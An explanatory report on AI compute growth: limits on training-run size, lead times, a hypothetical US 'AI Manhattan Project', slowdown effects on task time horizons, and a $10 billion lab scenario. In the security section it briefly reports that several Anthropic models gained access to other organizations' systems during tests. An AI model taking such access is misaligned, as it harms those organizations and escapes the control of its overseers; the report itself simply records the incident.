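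The useful batch size increases as models improve, but slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute. With ten times the compute, a model trained by the Chinchilla rule needs 3.2 times as much text, but its batches can be only 1.5 times as large. The run then needs 2.2 times as many steps, so each step has to take less than half as long for the run to finish in the same three months.

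Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month training run on H100-generation hardware, chips start to lose much of their efficiency above about 10^28 FLOP. Special high-speed connections could raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. At about 10^31 FLOP, a run of that length becomes impossible no matter how many chips it uses.

The last figure follows from a short calculation:

- A model with 100 blocks of layers needs at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for each step. At about 9 millionths of a second each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
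- Three months therefore allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model has 4.3 × 10^14 parameters, and training it takes 6 × 4.3 × 10^14 × 8.6 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

These limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and wider models with fewer layers, or much larger batches, would raise them. But they fall with the square of the time available, so in a one-month run efficiency would start to drop at about 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^28. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it lists, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory that wants to finish in a month could therefore lose efficiency on runs not much larger than those of 2025.

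The limit is further away for three-month runs. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 10^28 FLOP around mid-2027. The calculation covers only training on text. Reinforcement learning has its own delay, because a model has to finish writing an answer before the training program can score it.

### Pauses for safety and security

Security concerns can also delay training. Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). It also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after several of its models gained access to other organizations' systems during tests.

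More money can pay for security engineers, but they still need time to find the weaknesses and check the repairs. Under long-term contracts, the company keeps paying for its chips during the pause, but it can use them for other work.

Even a short pause matters because the field moves so quickly. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it grows by about 25% a month. A laboratory that falls a month behind would need 25% more effective compute than planned to catch up. Such pauses could become more common if regulators require more testing. In its prospectus, Anthropic mentions a demand for information from the US Federal Trade Commission and warns that official scrutiny could delay releases.

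### Do longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

In its piece on lead times, Epoch AI argues that these delays become a bigger problem as laboratories grow. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to invest in stages and see the results of each before paying for the next. As projects get larger, each stage takes longer, so investors wait longer for those results.

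OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the piece appeared, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adding the longer lead times moves the date to about 2035. This later date is sensitive to the assumed delay, which Epoch AI mostly puts at one year per tenfold increase, though in one passage it gives eight months and says that four months is also plausible.

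The evidence from 2026 is mixed so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Meta's Hyperion data center also looks much less delayed than it did in 2025, when Epoch AI expected a cluster there of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI has since projected a capacity of 3.7 million H100 equivalents there in January 2028.

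Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. Broadcom, a large supplier, was not slowing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

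OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 also implies faster growth than Epoch AI assumed. Investors were evidently willing to pay for the next stage before seeing the results of the last one. But their willingness has a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding, which gives lenders and shareholders more say over how fast they build.

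### How much a government could speed things up

A government could remove part of the financial limit. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked what the United States could build if it spent as large a share of its economy on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. At their peaks, the bomb program cost 0.4% of national output a year and the Moon program 0.8%. The same shares of 2025 output would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

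Berg and Ho estimated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and about two years earlier than the existing trend would reach it. The higher budget gives a similar result:

- Three years at $244 billion, with 80% spent on hardware, comes to $586 billion.
- The price in 2025 was about $1 for 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and Berg and Ho expected that to improve by 30% a year.
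- Running the resulting chips for 100 days at 40% utilization, with faster 8-bit arithmetic, gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

A second method starts from Nvidia's sales. It gives 27 million H100 equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

All those chips in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought this was achievable because US companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim priority for equipment. They estimated that the power supply would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

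Prices have since been less favorable than the estimate assumed, but even if computing power per dollar didn't improve at all over the three years, the first calculation would still give 0.9 × 10^29 FLOP. The larger problem is that the extra demand could itself drive up prices, an effect Berg and Ho acknowledge they left out. The memory shortage of 2026 shows that prices can rise sharply even without a national project.

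The end-of-2027 date is less realistic now, because the calculation assumes three years of spending before then and a project that began in late 2026 would have missed most of them. The planned run is also about 20 times larger than the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect ordinary connections between chips to become a serious problem, so it would need better networks or new training methods to reach 40% utilization.

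Berg and Ho also note that developers normally test a large increase in size through a series of smaller runs, which take time that money can't fully replace. So a project that got all its chips on schedule might still not know how to use them well. But much of the gain wouldn't require new chips, because putting the compute that US companies already had under one organization would by itself bring the largest run forward by about a year.

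### What slower growth would do to capability

If compute grows more slowly, capability should too, but estimates differ on how much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict a large effect. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends only on research compute. A slowdown therefore reduces growth through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

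Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at steady rates up to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, this implies:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute had been doubling every seven months, like the time horizon, and slowed to doubling every 14, the time horizon's doubling time would also become 14 months. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and one working month (about 167 hours) is 6.2 doublings longer. Models would reach that horizon in early 2029 at the old rate and in late 2032 at the slower one.

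Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. If spending follows those projections, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because models would be further from that goal when the slowdown began.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the theory with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use much the same methods across different sizes. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains leveled off a little for the largest models. Most of these horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

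The weakest part is the assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on compute, which would mean that neither more staff nor AI assistants can speed it up. But when METR investigated Anthropic, it attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to the use of AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. AI assistants also need compute, so a shortage would still slow research, but progress evidently isn't strictly proportional to compute.

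In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, already close to that level. The seven-year delay is therefore better treated as a pessimistic case, in which growth in compute slows and AI research assistants don't make up for it.

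### What $10 billion could change

Suppose a laboratory receives an unexpected $10 billion in November 2026. It has 2,000 research staff and already spends $12 billion a year on compute for development, about Anthropic's rate in the first half of the year. At $2.74 an hour for each H100, $12 billion a year pays for about 500,000 H100s running all the time.

The price of owning chips is based on the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost, including buildings and power equipment, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. The table shows one way to divide the money.

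| When | Purchase | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 50,000 rented H100s | $3.53 an hour | $0.4 billion |
| Months 7–12 | 333,000 rented H100 equivalents | $2.74 an hour | $4.0 billion |
| Months 1–24 | 250 more researchers | $1 million a year each | $0.5 billion |
| From months 18–24 | A data center with 102,000 H100 equivalents | $50,000 each | $5.1 billion |

**After 3 months**, little has changed. The laboratory has found some expensive spare chips, which give it 10% more compute for development. If the earlier formula holds, with a weight of two-thirds on compute and an elasticity of 1, research effort rises by about 7%. Few of the new researchers have started, and those who have are still learning the codebase. The laboratory may have improved an existing model with extra reinforcement learning, but it has no larger model.

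**After 12 months**, the laboratory could have a better model. A 100-day run on the 333,000 rented chips costs $2.2 billion and performs about 10^27 FLOP at 35% utilization. One of the largest runs of 2026 may have cost about $2.3 billion, so the laboratory could nearly double such a run. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, doubling a run equals about three months of normal progress. The remaining $1.8 billion pays for experiments, and the new researchers raise research effort by about 4%.

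This part of the plan is optimistic. At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, the rented chips would need about 520 megawatts. SemiAnalysis describes large rental deals as 50 or 100 megawatts or more, usually for four or five years. The laboratory would need the equivalent of at least five 100-megawatt deals, on unusually short terms. If the chips arrived three months late, the new model would miss the 12-month mark.

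**After 24 months**, the new data center is probably open. If the laboratory's compute has tripled each year, as OpenAI's spending has, the laboratory already has the equivalent of 4.5 million H100s, and the new site adds only 2%. If its budget has stayed flat, the site adds 20%. The chips will keep working for several more years, but the laboratory loses the rented ones unless somebody pays to renew the contracts.

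The laboratory would gain more if it knew about the money a year in advance. It could then reserve chips and power at long-term prices, hire gradually, and finish its experiments by the time the new capacity arrived.
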